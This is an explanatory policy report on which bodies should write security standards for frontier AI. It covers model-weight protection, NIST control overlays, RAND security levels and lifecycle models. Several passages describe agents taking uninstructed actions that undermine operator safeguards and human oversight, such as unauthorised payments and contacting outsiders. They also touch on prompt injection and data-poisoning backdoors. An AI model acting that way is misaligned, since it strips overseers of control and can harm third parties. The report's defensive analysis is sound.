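# Who should write security standards for frontier AI: NIST, industry forums and government agencies

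## What a security standard is and who could write one for frontier AI

A security standard is an agreed written description of what an organisation should do to protect a system, precise enough that an outsider can check whether the organisation has done it. It consists mostly of controls, which are specific safeguards that an assessor can inspect. A control might require two people to approve any export of a sensitive file, or require a record of every login. Banks, hospitals and defence contractors have followed such standards for decades.

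Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Its developers need security standards too. In the United States, the obvious candidate to write them is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that publishes much of the country's cybersecurity guidance. The national security agencies probably know more about the attackers, while the developers know more about the systems and have their own industry forum. The choice among them depends partly on what needs protecting and partly on how much force the standard should have.

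### What has to be secured

Much of what a frontier developer most needs to protect is its models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model responds to any input. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can run it on other computers, where the developer can't monitor it, and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Other assets produce and serve the weights. An attacker who can alter the training data can plant behaviour in the finished model. The code contains training methods that rivals want, and tampering with it can spoil a training run. The computers hold the weights, data and code. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, listed similar assets in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a May workshop: the model, the training pipeline, the autonomous agent and the inference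 endpoint, which receives users' requests and returns the model's answers. NIST's plans after the workshop cover training and testing data, models, agents, supporting infrastructure and the supply chain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Unlike the other items in both lists, an AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, often with little supervision. A developer therefore has to protect other people from the agent as well as protect the agent from attackers. On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices for this problem jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices cover what agents do during training and testing, before customers use them.

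National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definition of an agent incident that underlies the practices. An agent incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or safeguards the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. The AI system is the source of an agent incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident the system or its information is the target. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys a command that someone hid in a web page. It includes cases where an agent, acting on its own, makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders without permission. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly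 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026.

A security standard should arguably cover misconduct by a developer's own software, because many of the safeguards are the same as those used against untrusted people. The October practices recommend giving an agent the least access its task requires, running it on infrastructure that the developer discards afterwards, and routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. A security engineer would suggest similar measures for an untrusted contractor.

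The agencies call an agent incident an "SI control incident", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in its websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* points out that the order adopts the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technologies. That definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A spam filter plausibly qualifies, so a system does not have to outperform people to be called SI.

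Older regulations and contracts keep their wording, so federal documents from 2026 use both "AI" and "super intelligence". NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the day after the order. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). AI remains the ordinary word outside official names.

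### One requirement in four forms

A requirement that a developer restrict who can copy its model weights could take the form of a guideline, a voluntary standard, a certification or a regulation.

As a guideline, it is advice that a developer can follow, adapt or ignore. The October practices contain something close to a real example. They advise developers to map and restrict the ways an agent could persist, such as planting code that reopens its access later, and they flag the copying of model weights as a channel of particular concern. It would be hard to declare a developer non-compliant with this advice, because "restrict" leaves open how much restriction is enough. NIST often circulates a guideline as a draft before settling the text. It released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI increases what people can do, as a draft on 24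 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February.

A voluntary standard has to be more exact. It might require that no single employee can export weights from the training cluster, that two named people approve each export, that the system log every attempt, and that someone outside the team review the log each month. The body that publishes the standard normally agrees on such wording with the people who will use it. A developer can then claim to conform, and the claim is either true or false. The standard is not binding unless a law, a contract or a purchaser requires it.

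Certification adds an outside check without changing that text. An assessor reads the access lists, tries to export a file with only one approval, checks a sample of the logs, and issues a certificate that covers particular systems for a set period. Customers then rely on the assessor's word instead of the developer's, so somebody must also write rules for assessors.

An audit can fall well short of certification. On the day of the naming order, executives of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing, among other things, to appoint an independent external auditor. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection operate properly. One page leaves little room to specify what those controls must be. Two companies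 could both pass with very different rules about who can copy weights, and a customer would learn little from comparing their audit reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which may in time give auditors common requirements to check.

A regulation is a rule by which a legislature, or an agency acting under a statute, requires developers to restrict copying and sets a penalty for failure. Federal policy on frontier models has so far avoided this approach. The main instrument is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or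 permitting for new models. Several states, however, do impose requirements. Crowell & Moring list state requirements for transparency plans and critical incident reports, as well as safety audits in Illinois, and note that Congress is considering a bill with similar elements, the FRONTIER Act.

### How a voluntary document gains force

A document that starts as advice can become an obligation without anyone rewriting it, most simply through procurement. A government department that buys AI services can make conformity with a standard a condition of the sale, so the developer must conform or lose the customer. NIST has announced an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. Because the agreement concerns evaluation in general, it shows that this route exists but not that anyone has used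 it to impose a rule on model weights.

Private contracts work in the same way and can pass a requirement on to other companies. A bank that buys access to a model can require the developer to follow a named standard. The developer may then have to require the same of the cloud company that stores the weights, which has no dealings with the bank.

Insurers could add to the pressure on developers to follow a standard by charging more, or refusing cover, when a developer can't show who is able to copy its weights. The evidence for this is thin. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Models And Cybersecurity Readiness* lists insurers, along with regulators, customers, boards and counterparties, among those to whom a company must later explain what it did in an incident. That gives the company a reason to follow a recognised standard, but it doesn't show that any insurer already requires one for frontier AI.

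The last route is a statute that cites the standard. The law can require developers to comply, or it can encourage them to, for example by treating those who do as having met a broader legal duty of care. In either case, the law's drafters avoid the technical work and give considerable influence to whoever wrote the standard.

The federal definition of AI shows how far a borrowed text can spread. Congress put it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, and agencies have since built it into contract requirements, reporting obligations, grant programmes and guidance, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The executive order that rebrands AI gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition. If Congress adopts one, contractors will need to check whether duties they accepted under the old wording have changed. Mondaq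 also warns that federal vocabulary could diverge from the terms in state laws and international industry standards. A catalogue of several hundred security controls would give later drafters far more to borrow than a one-sentence definition.

So it matters who writes a document, even a voluntary one, because the writer may be drafting a future legal duty, possibly without the procedures that a legislature or regulator would have to follow. The signatories of the White House Accord partly acknowledge this, since its text allows that turning their commitments into law may make sense "over time".

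### The candidate authors

Two NIST units could write the standards. The Information Technology Laboratory produces much of NIST's long-standing cybersecurity guidance. The newer unit, CAISSI, deals directly with AI developers. According to the mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

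CAISSI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It was first renamed in June 2025, when its purpose also changed. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's announcement: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." By "these standards" the department meant what it called censorship and regulations. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes a later instruction to NIST, including the centre, from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and incident-response frameworks take account of AI.

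The NSA handles both signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and its cybersecurity arm focuses on national security systems and military suppliers. SISC is the NSA's AI security centre. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure defend theirs. CAISSI, SISC and CISA developed the October practices together, with comments from members of a NIST consortium's task group on agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

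MITRE is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government. It maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of the methods attackers use against AI systems. NIST, another candidate to write the standards, has made an award to MITRE for new AI centres, including one for manufacturing productivity.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit supported by leading AI developers. Its members are the companies that any security standard for frontier AI would affect most. The forum was on the agenda of a NIST workshop in May 2026, and NIST's slides for the workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), included an item on the forum's information sharing.

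Formal standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopt standards by a published consensus procedure, with participants from many countries. The US government treats these bodies partly as a place to compete. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, CAISI's initiative promotes industry-led standards for agents and American leadership in international bodies. CAISI's mission statement also refers to US "dominance" of international standards, and delegates from other countries may discount American proposals because of it.

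### The division of labour proposed in 2023

Three years before the October practices, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to divide this work among the bodies that then existed. Their paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), starts from defence in depth, a principle common to nuclear safety and cybersecurity, which holds that an organisation should have several layers of protection and not rely solely on any one of them. Because it is difficult to know which layers are missing, the researchers borrowed three methods from cybersecurity for identifying them.

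A functional approach groups security work by purpose and assigns controls to each desired outcome. It helps identify needs that affect a whole organisation, such as protection against malicious insiders, but gives little help in setting priorities. A lifecycle approach assigns activities to the stages of building and running a model. It encourages developers to deal with problems early, but can miss work that doesn't belong to a particular stage. A threat-based approach starts from attackers' methods and matches defences to them. Its limitation, according to Ee and colleagues, is that it deals only with adversaries.

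They regarded the three approaches as complementary and advised developers and policymakers to begin with the functional one, because NIST had already published an AI Risk Management Framework to build on. The available lifecycle models lacked consensus, and ATLAS had limited detail on frontier risks. They tested the functional and lifecycle approaches on the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023, and found gaps in governance, in pre-deployment reviews that depend on risk assessment results, and in monitoring and incident response after deployment.

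Their seven recommendations each name the actors who could carry them out:

| Approach | Recommendation | Named actors |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 1. Agree which activities in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework have the highest priority for frontier developers | NIST (or the FMF), with input from researchers |
| Functional | 2. Develop a detailed catalogue of controls | NIST, or industry bodies such as the FMF or the Partnership on AI |
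| Lifecycle | 3. Establish a detailed lifecycle framework, with safety and security activities at each stage | FMF and/or NIST |
| Lifecycle | 4. Pursue research that moves safety and security work earlier in development | Frontier developers, philanthropists, government research funders |
| Threat-based | 5. Restructure and expand ATLAS to cover attacks on frontier AI | FMF, MITRE and/or frontier developers |
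| Threat-based | 6. Develop a common taxonomy of the ways malicious users turn frontier models against others | FMF, MITRE and/or frontier developers |
| Threat-based | 7. Assess and monitor the effects of frontier AI on the ten most vulnerable National Critical Functions, the services on which the country most depends | CISA |

Parts of the October 2023 scheme are out of date. It predates CAISI, even under its first name. Its list of actors omits the formal standards bodies and the NSA, which later helped write the 2026 practices. The third approach covers only adversaries, so it excludes agent incidents, which the agencies define as events that no adversary instructed. A record of how agents get around their limits would have to go elsewhere unless that approach were broadened.

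The larger difficulty is that only the seventh recommendation has a single owner. The first three, which would produce the catalogue of controls and the lifecycle framework, are assigned to NIST or the FMF, with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with civil society groups, as a further option for the catalogue. There are hints of a preference. NIST comes first in the entries on priorities and controls, while the FMF comes first in the entry on the lifecycle, for which the paper's summary names only the FMF. Preferring the FMF there would make sense if a lifecycle framework depends on details that only developers have, and the recommendation does call for such details.

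NIST and the FMF are poor substitutes for each other. NIST is a public agency whose documents pass easily into procurement and law. The FMF depends on the support of the companies whose conduct its standards would describe, and those companies have the most detailed knowledge of what makes a control workable. The table gives no rule for choosing between the two bodies, and no guidance for a developer if both publish a catalogue or if each waits for the other. Leaving the choice open may have looked harmless in 2023, when the FMF was less than three months old and somebody urgently needed to start.

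## Catalogues of security controls

In 2023, Ee and colleagues asked for a catalogue of controls for frontier AI, modelled on NIST's Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), which lists about 1,000 cybersecurity controls. AI had no equivalent. NIST has since begun adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems, but most of what it has released so far concerns organisations that use AI, and very little concerns the few companies that build frontier models.

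### How SP 800-53 works

The current edition of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sorts its controls into 20 families, such as access control, personnel security and incident response. Each family contains base controls and enhancements, which extend or strengthen a base control. An organisation that selects an enhancement must also implement the base control.

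One entry, AU-4, requires an organisation to allocate enough storage to keep audit records, the logs of what happened on a system, for as long as its own retention rules specify. An enhancement requires the organisation to move the records to a different system at a frequency it chooses. The retention rules and the frequency are blanks for the organisation to fill in, which NIST calls "organization-defined parameters". Some parameters accept any value, while others offer a fixed list of options. The chosen value becomes part of the control, and an assessor checks the system against the completed statement. An organisation that picks an undemanding value can therefore pass the assessment without being very secure.

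To choose from a catalogue of 1,000 controls, an organisation first judges whether a breach of the system would have a low, moderate or high impact. Each rating has a baseline, which is a ready-made selection of controls. The organisation tailors it by dropping controls that don't apply, adding others and filling in details the catalogue leaves open. Assessors then read documents, interview staff and test the safeguards. Federal agencies must follow this process for their own systems, so many of their contractors and cloud suppliers know it well.

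An overlay is a set of controls tailored once for many organisations with similar systems. Its writers can select controls, reword them, set parameter values and add guidance. A hospital and a bank that run the same kind of AI system could both start from one overlay and adjust it.

SP 800-53 also covers organisations that share infrastructure, which matters for AI developers that rent computers. A developer can inherit some controls, such as guards and locked doors, from the company that runs the data centre. Other controls are hybrid, with each company implementing a part, and NIST warns that these create risk when it is unclear who does what. A developer that keeps copies of its weights with several cloud companies would have to agree that division with each one.

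### Frameworks that list outcomes

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is more general. It groups desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that an organisation has evaluated and documented the security and resilience of its AI system. A developer could achieve that by hiring experts to spend three months trying to steal the model's weights, or by writing a short memo. The framework helps an organisation notice topics it has neglected, but it gives an assessor little to test.

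The 2023 gap analysis by Ee and colleagues illustrates both points. They found gaps in governance, pre-deployment review, and post-deployment monitoring and incident response just by comparing the companies' July commitments to the White House with the categories in each framework. They needed no inside knowledge of the companies.

The same method is much weaker where a commitment exists but is vague. One July 2023 commitment was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. A comparison by category counts this topic as covered, however little a company invests. To judge whether the safeguards would stop anyone, an analyst would need a list of controls to compare them with. The gaps are now mainly of historical interest. However, the October 2026 practices on agent incidents only partly fill the last one, because they cover agents before customers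 use them, while the gap Ee and colleagues identified comes afterwards.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, released as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, is another outcome framework. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), from NIST and MITRE, started from the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and considered what AI changes about each. The profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. Even organisations with no AI of their own have to deal with the last of these.

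The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project page under its new name, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, an analysis from the law firm Wilson Elser, describe the profile as guidance for organisations adopting AI tools and expect an initial public draft to follow. That seems a fair description of the main audience, though NIST includes AI development in the profile's scope, so frontier developers can use it too. But the audience also includes organisations that have not started using AI, and a document for such a broad readership is unlikely to cover who may export a file of model weights.

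### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) is the project closest to the catalogue that Ee and colleagues wanted. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026. It plans to cover the project's five use cases in four volumes, plus an introductory volume on method. The status column below follows the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

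| Planned report | Use case | Main audience | Status on 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | None (overview and method) | All readers of the series | Outlined in January 2026, no public draft |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Organisations that use AI to forecast or classify | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Organisations that use assistants and large language models | No draft |
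| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Developers | No draft |
| IR 8605D | Using a single agent; using several agents together (two use cases) | Organisations that use agents | No draft |

The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft of one use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST (2026) moved the target for the first two volumes to that year's third quarter, which ended in June. In October, the project page still had nothing newer than the outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027, if it has the resources.

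The outline at least shows how NIST writes an overlay. It concerns predictive AI, and its two example users are a company that forecasts when machines will need maintenance and an employer that screens CVs. NIST starts with its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and looks for SP 800-53 controls that counter each attack. It notes which of these controls an organisation should already have, then tailors the selection to the use case. Every entry lists the relevant attacks and the stages at which the control applies (training, deployment and maintenance).

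NIST has filled in eleven sample entries. Six are enhancements that the moderate baseline leaves out, so an organisation that had implemented only that baseline would take on new requirements. None of the eleven rewords a control. The entry on vulnerability scanning proposes values for a blank in the control, so that an organisation would scan when it deploys a system and after any significant change to the model. The other ten only add to the discussion, the explanatory text beside a control. Assessors check the completed control statement, so the added text explains a requirement without making it stricter. The explanation can still be useful. In the entry on least privilege, for example, NIST tells organisations to apply the rule to AI agents and training pipelines as well as to people. An assessor who looked only at employees' accounts would miss those agents and pipelines. NIST describes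 the entries as illustrative and lists nearly 50 more candidates, so the finished overlay may go further.

A more basic problem for frontier developers is that the outline assumes the AI system has a moderate impact rating and its operator already follows the moderate baseline. NIST defines a moderate impact as serious and a high impact as severe or catastrophic. A moderate rating seems about right for a system that screens CVs, but it's hard to defend for the weights of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in other people's software. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and said it would revisit it, so the developer volume might start from the high baseline instead.

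According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, that volume would map SP 800-53 controls onto two earlier documents. SP 800-218A covers secure software development for generative AI and identifies which parts of a model matter most for security, while the draft AI 800-1 covers the risk that people misuse a model. A developer's security team could use the mapping to turn "protect the weights" into specific controls that it may already implement. This would be useful, but NIST is addressing AI developers in general, including start-ups that train small models for reading invoices. Controls that are reasonable for both such a start-up and a frontier developer may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

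### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, took attackers as its starting point in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines five security levels, each named after the strongest kind of attacker that a developer at that level can probably keep away from its weights:

- Security level 1: amateurs.
- Security level 2: professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them and put modest effort into any one target.
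- Security level 3: criminal syndicates and malicious insiders.
- Security level 4: routine operations by the most capable state cyber organisations.
- Security level 5: the operations to which those same organisations give top priority.

RAND's researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, judged which attackers could carry out each one, and proposed a preliminary set of measures for each security level. The measures for the top level included completely isolated networks and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. The researchers thought no developer could reach this level quickly, or without help from the national security community.

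An impact rating describes how bad a breach would be, while a security level describes who could cause one. A government worried about a particular rival state can ask for "level 4" and convey roughly what it wants, which it can't do by asking for a "moderate baseline". But the levels are hard to verify. A developer can hire a team to imitate a criminal syndicate, but it can't commission a top-priority operation by a hostile intelligence service. In practice, an assessor would have to check for particular safeguards and trust that they are enough to meet the level, so the levels need a catalogue of controls to go with them. The SL5 Task Force has since been trying to work out what a developer would have to build to meet the top level.

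### A worked example: capping outbound traffic

As an illustration, suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) and the developer limits all traffic leaving the network that holds them to 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to copy the weights out. If someone reviews the traffic logs once a month, the developer gets at least six chances to notice the theft.

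The 200-day estimate depends on several assumptions. Legitimate traffic uses part of the allowance, and if it takes 9 gigabytes a day, the thief needs 2,000 days unless he can displace that traffic. He might compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and finish in 50 days. If the developer keeps copies in ten data centres, each with its own cap, a thief with access to all of them could take a different tenth from each and finish in 20 days. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk that holds the weights.

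SP 800-53 includes an enhancement on preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of information. The text, as reproduced in *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)* by Cloudaware, a cloud management company, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. The discussion section of *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration* lists several techniques, including analysing traffic for departures from the expected volume. The developer could adopt the cap to meet the requirement, but it could also use other methods, and the test frequency is the only value the text leaves for it to set. The moderate baseline omits this enhancement. Cloudaware lists it under the high tier of FedRAMP, the programme through which the federal government approves cloud services.

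NIST's outline for predictive AI adds the enhancement to the overlay, which would improve on the baseline, but it sets no limit on traffic. The entry applies only to deployment and maintenance. NIST reasons that exfiltration may do less damage during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. This is nearly backwards for a frontier developer, because the weights become worth stealing well before release and the developer saves copies of them throughout training. Much of the added discussion concerns attackers who extract information about the training data or the model by using the application, which is a different problem from someone copying the file of weights.

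An overlay for frontier developers could specify the cap directly. A fixed number of gigabytes would soon be out of date as models change size, so the overlay might instead require that a full copy of the weights take at least 180 days to leave by any monitored channel. The developer in the example would meet that requirement with 20 days to spare. An assessor could check compliance with a measurement and a division.

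To meet a security level, the developer would also have to consider who could defeat the cap. An administrator can raise a cap set in software, so that alone wouldn't stop the malicious insiders of level 3. A link that physically can't carry more than 10 gigabytes a day is much harder to tamper with, which is presumably why RAND's researchers specified physical limits at the top level. But an intelligence service might still recruit someone to remove the disks. The developer would therefore need much more than the cap to claim level 5, and it couldn't learn that from NIST's entry or a 180-day rule.

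### What companies asked NIST for in 2026

In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents and whether the existing frameworks needed extensions for them. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive responses. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a separate one. Amazon, Microsoft, several trade associations and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took roughly this view.

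This is decent evidence that people would be willing to use an overlay, but weaker evidence that extending SP 800-53 is the best way to secure agents. Many of the respondents have already paid to comply with NIST's frameworks, or sell products that help others comply, and a new framework would cost them money. The Georgetown centre sells no such product, so its agreement is more informative than another trade association's would be.

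The respondents also largely agreed that the main threat was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, two respondents cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences more than 90% of the time. Several respondents therefore argued that a model's tendency to refuse bad instructions shouldn't count as a control, and that a system outside the model has to enforce limits with fixed rules. Respondents most often recommended least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs. NIST, the NSA and CISA included all three in the practices they published in October.

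Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing federal definitions of an incident don't cover harm caused by an agent with valid permission. The October practices supplied a definition that does. The inquiry may not have led to that definition, since agent incidents were in the news all summer, but it shows that developers had identified the problem by March.

The reply from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), dated 9 March, is less enthusiastic about extending old methods. The forum argues that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings, but that nobody designed them for risks arising in the model itself or in the software built around it. Its letter raises four concerns:

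- rogue actions, meaning unintended or harmful behaviour by an agent;
- disclosure of sensitive data;
- attacks on a model's integrity, such as poisoned training data that plants a hidden trigger;
- unsafe configuration, such as weak authentication.

The forum names prompt injection as a core driver of rogue actions, but the agencies' later definition of an agent incident excludes cases where an agent obeys someone else's hidden command. A developer that relied mainly on defenses against prompt injection to prevent rogue actions would have been poorly prepared for the incidents that followed in the summer.

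In its letter, the Frontier Model Forum asked for research and guidance on how to grant agents access to tools, how several agents should interact securely, how to resist prompt injection, how to make agents reliable enough for high-stakes work, and how to evaluate them. The letter does not mention SP 800-53 or overlays, and it offers no list of controls for NIST to adopt. It is a three-page reply to someone else's questions, so it is limited evidence of the Forum's views. Still, the developers' own forum was asking a government agency for guidance on agents' access to tools, a subject on which its members have more experience than almost anyone.

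### NIST or the developers as author

The best argument for having NIST write the catalogue is its method. SP 800-53 separates each requirement from the values that fill it in, ties both to an assessment, and lets organisations reuse work they have already done. NIST also publishes drafts and takes comments from anyone, so critics can see what changed. But the method is slow: fourteen months after the concept paper, NIST had published only one outline, and it covered the kind of AI least like a frontier model. The agencies' practices on agent incidents suggest that NIST can publish faster when it writes plain guidelines, but that these lack the precision that makes a catalogue useful.

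NIST also has the advantage of neutrality, because it sells no models or security products. Wallsten and Oh Lam illustrate why this matters with digital identities for agents, where several companies are promoting their own designs. If NIST chose one, every other company would have to build around it, and the winner would have a lasting advantage. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any single company could capture the process at present, because the respondents work at so many different layers of the industry. I expect the process to be easier to capture for frontier weights, because only a handful of companies would be subject to the controls and those same companies would supply most of the facts.

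 The variety of respondents to an inquiry about agents says little about that narrower group.

NIST's documents also spread easily through the federal government, where agencies already use SP 800-53 to buy and assess systems. Wallsten and Oh Lam also expect courts to treat a NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases. But a federal customer mainly assesses the service it buys. That assessment may not cover the cluster where a developer trains its next model, even though the most valuable weights are there. In that case, federal adoption would protect government services well but leave the training cluster's security much the same, unless the purchasing terms explicitly covered the cluster.

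The case for the developers is that they know their own systems. In the traffic example, someone has to decide whether a cap of 10 gigabytes a day is workable. Models produce text in word fragments called tokens, and at about four bytes per token the cap allows roughly 2.5 billion tokens of output a day. That might be plenty for a research cluster but far too little for a popular chatbot. NIST can't tell which without the developer's traffic figures, and a cap that interrupts the service every afternoon would soon be dropped.

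Developers can supply this knowledge without writing the standard, as companies already do when they comment on NIST's drafts. They also know less than the intelligence agencies about what a state attacker would try. And although developers are best placed to say what limit is workable, they have a reason to ask for a loose one, since every restriction on the network slows research. SP 800-53 leaves most such values to the organisation, which suits a hospital that knows its own needs and suffers much of the harm from a breach. When a frontier developer loses its weights, much of the harm falls on other people, so there is a good argument for an overlay that sets the minimum and requires developers to produce their traffic figures if they want a higher cap.

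## Lifecycle models of AI development

Lifecycle models divide the making and use of a system into stages and assign security duties to each. They address when a control must be in place and who must install it. A catalogue can describe a cap on outbound traffic precisely without specifying either the timing or whether the developer or the company that rents out the computers is responsible. The timing matters because the cap does little good if it takes effect on the day of release, months after the developer saved the first copy of the weights.

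### Precedents from software

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle began in the early 2000s as a set of mandatory practices for the company's programmers. Ee and colleagues describe a 2010 version with five core phases: requirements, design, implementation, verification and release. Programmers took security training before the first phase, and incident response followed the last. Microsoft spread 16 practices across the sequence, so a team could look up what it had to do before moving to the next phase.

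Much of the benefit comes from "shifting left", which means moving security work earlier on a timeline that runs from left to right. A flaw is usually cheaper to fix before other parts of the system depend on it. Ee and colleagues compare a late discovery to finishing a skyscraper and then finding defects in steel rods that nobody tested early on. They also give the example of programmers who think about logging only at the end, when they may already have written code whose security events are hard to record. This example applies well to AI agents, because a developer that wants to know what an agent did in its first test needs working logs before that test.

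Microsoft's phases suit teams that finish one phase before starting the next. Many software teams now release small changes continuously, so DevSecOps (development, security and operations) builds security into a repeating loop. This fits modern practice better but is vaguer, and in 2023 Ee and colleagues found no definitive account of which processes DevSecOps requires. Microsoft has since cut its list to 12 practices and no longer assigns them to phases.

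Frontier development resembles both patterns. The main training run is long and expensive to repeat, which is a good reason to do some checks before it starts. Afterwards the developer may fine-tune, test and update the model many times, so a requirement that applies only once, at the end of a "testing" stage, would miss most of those changes.

Some older software development methods don't transfer to AI models. Automated analysis of source code can find bugs in the program that trains a model but not in the model itself. Aviation engineers trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it, which depends on people being able to read the code. Ee and colleagues think that standard would be extremely hard to meet for a frontier model. Shifting left, or addressing risks earlier in development, would instead mean measures such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data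 or deciding before training what behaviour would stop a release.

### Where the models draw their lines

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up a general model of AI development, and NIST included a six-stage version in its AI Risk Management Framework. Ee and colleagues adapted that version to frontier AI. They combined training and alignment (further training that shapes a model's behaviour) into one stage because alignment methods differ between companies and keep changing.

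*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is NIST guidance for developers that adds advice on AI to the agency's existing framework for secure software. It sorts tasks by purpose, such as preparing the organisation or responding to vulnerabilities, for organisations to fit into whatever lifecycle they use. Its scope runs from finding data to evaluating the model and integrating it into other software, and stops before deployment.

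| Work | OECD model, NIST version | Ee and colleagues | SP 800-218A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and design | Plan and design | Plan scope and design architecture | In scope |
| Data | Collect and process data | Collect and process data | In scope only for data used in development |
| Training | Build and use model | Train and align model | In scope |
| Testing | Verify and validate | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate (can overlap with training) | In scope |
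| Release | Deploy and use | Staged deployment, starting with trusted parties | Out of scope |
| Operation | Operate and monitor | Operate and monitor | Out of scope |
| First continuous monitoring | Operation | Operation | Development |

The last row matters most for security. In the OECD model and the version by Ee and colleagues, continuous monitoring begins once the system is in operation. Booth and colleagues call for continuous monitoring in every development environment that holds a model or its weights, and rate the task a high priority.

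NIST's recommendations are also more specific about weights. They include risk-proportionate measures such as encryption and approval by more than one person, and they suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights. But the document doesn't cover the weights once a developer deploys the model, when they are at least as valuable to a thief. NIST also describes the document as a starting point and not a checklist, so an assessor could not easily fail anyone for ignoring it.

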